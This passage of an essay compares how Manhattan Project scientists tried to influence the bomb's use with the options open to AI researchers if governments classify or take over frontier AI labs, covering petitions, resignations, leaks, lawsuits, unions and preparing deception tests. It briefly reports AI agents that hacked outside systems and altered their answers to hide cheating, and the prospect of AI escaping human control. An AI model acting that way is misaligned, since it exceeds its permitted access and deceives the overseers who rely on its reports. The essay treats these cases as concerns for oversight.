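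By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wanted to influence how the United States used the bomb. A committee of seven under James Franck, including Szilard, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would damage trust in America and start a nuclear arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. On 12 June Franck and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, took the report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. They could not see him and left it with his staff. Compton added a note saying the report left out the lives the bomb might save. Four days later a panel of four senior physicists, including Compton, Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, said it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

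Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, and 69 colleagues at Chicago signed the version dated 17 July. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and to consider his moral responsibilities even then. Oppenheimer discouraged people from circulating it at Los Alamos. Szilard sent it through official channels, as his colleagues wanted, and this gave the officers in charge control of the timing:

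- **24 July.** Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols.
- **25 July.** Nichols sent it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. The order to use the bomb went out the same day.
- **1 August.** Groves had it delivered to Stimson's office.

Truman apparently never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, the Army classified it.

The scientists did better when they could speak publicly. In late 1945 they campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in controlling atomic energy, and Congress chose a civilian commission instead. The scientists no longer had to send their arguments through Groves, and members of Congress wanted to hear from the people who had built the bomb.

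In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a former research scientist there, describes trying in 2026 to persuade the company not to sign a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon. He wrote a framework for government contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. He had lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote to the chief executive. Turner writes that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in, that nobody evaluated his framework, and that the company then quietly signed. He had easier access to the people in charge than Szilard did, but he was also asking them to give up something they wanted.

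Other AI researchers have addressed governments openly. In July, lab employees including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. On 23 September, Bengio told the UN Security Council about AI agents that had hacked outside systems and changed their answers to hide cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The next month, scientists also asked in an open letter for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

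Unlike Szilard's petition, these appeals came early enough for officials to act on them. But they are appeals for more government involvement, and officials may accept the warning without adopting the proposed remedy. Roosevelt's officials eventually took Szilard's 1939 warning seriously and built a bomb. A president who reads that AI research could soon escape human control might slow it down, or might put the Pentagon in charge of it.

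### Resigning

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, but he showed that much of their file on him was false. They let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. The first bomb test took place about seven months after he left.

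Rotblat's departure had little effect on the bomb, but he later helped found the Pugwash conferences in 1957. These let scientists from both sides of the Cold War talk privately about arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

Researchers who leave AI companies today can speak out much more publicly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of training research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone but stayed at the company. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet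 have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio asked more people to follow Coxon. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He acknowledged that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack, but thought they now had better places to work, including LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

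The most cautious researchers may be the first to leave. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them would press for a pause if a model behaved strangely. If 100 of those 200 resign, the lab loses a tenth of its researchers but half of those who would press for a pause. If officials then take over the lab, they will hear fewer objections. As current employees, Hubinger and Marks can at least see how the next model behaves, and they have shown that people in their position can speak bluntly in public.

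Some researchers who leave the labs can still use their expertise to influence them from outside. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he would soon join METR, a group that independently evaluates AI. Such a move means losing some inside knowledge, but it adds to the number of people outside the labs who can recognise a bad test.

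Others have resigned specifically over military work. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over its Pentagon agreement in March. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced its own classified agreement in April. She resigned in October. Neither company cancelled its agreement as a result. A threat by a whole team to resign would have more force, particularly while a rival lab could still hire them.

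### Leaks and whistleblowers

Joshua Fox proposed a way to influence secret projects before they started. In *Snowdenizing UFAI* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), he suggested that researchers pledge to fight unsafe projects, first through internal channels and then, if necessary, by telling the public.

Fox expected the pledge to work mainly by making managers suspicious of their staff. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, American intelligence agencies began requiring two people to work together when opening sensitive files, and probably became choosier about hiring. Such precautions slow work down. If managers knew that most people capable of building advanced AI had promised to expose a dangerous project, they would have to watch their staff more closely or hire less capable people.

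Fox's readers raised several good objections. One thought a government would hire people who hadn't signed, and so end up with fewer staff who cared about safety. Another pointed out that some countries would fear leaks more than others. Suspicion could then slow the country whose researchers were most willing to object, while a rival with more obedient staff carried on. A leak might also make a government speed up its project and hide it better.

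Leaks are rare, too. A reader estimated that about five million Americans had high security clearances and that there had been perhaps ten or twenty leaks for ethical reasons in two decades. At the higher figure, a project with 2,000 staff would have about a one-in-2,500 chance of such a leak each year. AI researchers who believe their work could kill everyone are probably more willing to speak out than most people with clearances. Even if they were a hundred times more willing, there would be only one leak every 25 years on average.

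Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Two years later, in June 2015, Congress voted to end that programme. Snowden faces charges under the Espionage Act and has lived in Russia since 2013. Congress acted soon enough to change a continuing surveillance programme, but a two-year delay would be much too long for an AI project near the critical moment.

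The law protects some people who report dangers without leaking secrets. Since January 2026, California has prohibited large AI developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. These rules were written for companies, and a researcher who published secrets from a federal project could not rely on them for protection.

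Inside an intelligence agency, the main route comes from a 1998 federal law:

1. An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible.
3. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

Three weeks is fairly quick, but the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and an official could argue that a dispute over how much testing a model needs is one of these. The committees also can't order a training run to stop. An employee tried under the Espionage Act for giving classified information to the press has no right to argue that the public needed to know.

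### Courts and organised staff

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on drone video for the Pentagon's Project Maven, and several resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

In early 2026 Google and OpenAI staff supported Anthropic in a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* quotes the letter, which urged both companies to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. Nearly 900 people had signed by 10 March, according to Nolan (2026), *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

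The previous day, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Jeff Dean, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. Such a brief lets people outside a case give the judge information or arguments. The signatories could tell the court how researchers at competing labs saw the dispute, but they could not bring Anthropic's claims themselves. To sue, a researcher needs a personal injury that a court can remedy, and fear of a dangerous AI is unlikely to count.

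Google signed its Pentagon agreement that April anyway. Close to 600 employees had objected when news of the likely deal leaked, and about a thousand had signed by early May. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why they had less influence than in 2018. Layoffs had made staff less secure, and managers expected AI to replace some engineers. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. Because its competitors had accepted similar terms, Google could also argue that refusing would be a business risk.

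The employees' defeat matters for safety as well as for military use. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard in its models that prevents the government from doing something lawful. The government therefore gained some influence over how the models behave without taking over the lab.

DeepMind's London staff are now seeking more permanent influence through a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The company says it has acted in good faith throughout. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), Steinhorn writes that a union would represent about 1,200 people and that its organisers want the right to refuse work on certain projects for ethical reasons.

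Winning the ballot would not give them that right. British law requires an employer to bargain with a union recognised this way only over pay, hours and holidays, so the staff would have to persuade or pressure DeepMind to agree to more. If they succeeded, a government that wanted DeepMind's help with a military model would have to deal with an organised workforce. The Pentagon could still ask Google's staff in California to do the work.

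### Preparing methods and contacts

Researchers can also prepare for a takeover they may be unable to prevent, by developing methods that the new managers could use immediately. American seismologists did something similar for nuclear arms control in 1986, when the American and Soviet governments disagreed over whether a ban on underground tests could be monitored. That July, the seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They showed that such monitoring was practical and politically possible, two years before the governments ran their own joint experiment.

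The seismologists needed Soviet permission but no secret information about the bombs. Before they have access to a state's model, AI researchers can likewise work on ways to detect deception, check a training run or enforce an agreement, and test these methods on models that anyone can download. LawZero and METR do work that a government could adopt, and officials who want limits could start from the language in Turner's contract framework.

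A method will be more useful if people other than its inventors can run it. Suppose a test for deception takes its inventors one day to run, but takes anyone else six weeks to learn. Officials who have allowed a month for testing will probably skip it. Clear instructions and software that works on an isolated network could matter more than a small improvement in accuracy. The inventors should also keep some of the test questions private, so that nobody trains a model on the answers.

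Personal contacts also take time to establish. Anthropic's vetting for top-secret clearance took 18 months, and an academic who first applied after a takeover might still be waiting when the critical moment had passed. If a few outside alignment researchers already had clearances, and officers knew which of them to call about a strange result, the project could get advice the same day. The researchers would have to accept limits on what they could say publicly.

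Outside researchers can't promise that a test developed on today's models will work on much more capable ones. Officials might also use a passed test as an excuse to go faster, as companies sometimes do. Researchers can therefore help by publishing a method together with its known failures and the kinds of model it hasn't been tried on.

### What classification takes away

The eight options differ in when they stop being useful and in how much access they require.

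| Option | When to use it | Can researchers reverse it? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold results | Before others find them | Yes, by publishing | The result |
| Hide or move abroad | While the project is still small | With difficulty | Control of the project |
| Publish | Before a secrecy order or classification | No | The result |
| Advise or petition | Before officials decide | Yes | Someone with authority who will read it |
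| Resign | While people can explain why and work elsewhere | Rarely | A job at the lab |
| Disclose wrongdoing | While outsiders still have time to act | No | Evidence from inside |
| Sue or organise staff | Months before the critical moment | Mostly | A legal injury, or many colleagues |
| Prepare methods and contacts | Years before the critical moment | Yes | None at first, then the model |

Once a government classifies a project, outsiders lose access to the information they would need to criticise it. Groves divided the Manhattan Project into compartments so that most workers knew only their own part, and the managers of an AI project could do the same. One employee might know that a model had failed a test, and another that managers planned to use it the following week, but neither would know enough to give a convincing warning.

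The restrictions continue after people leave. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit his writing to the agency before publishing it, but in 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it. A researcher who had signed a similar agreement could resign from a seized lab but could not safely write the kind of post that Coxon wrote.

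Courts also become less useful. The government can ask a judge to exclude evidence whose release would harm national security, and the judge may dismiss the whole case if it can't continue without that evidence. An employee might also lose their job because their security clearance was revoked, and judges seldom review the reasons for revoking a clearance.

Classification rules could apply to people who never worked for the state. American law treats much information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. In March 1979 the government used that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. No public American law treats AI research this way, but Congress could pass one if it came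 to see some training methods as weapon designs.

A government has the most trouble suppressing methods that researchers have already published. The managers of a classified project could still use the best published test for deception without asking permission, though secrecy might stop them from telling its inventor how well it worked.
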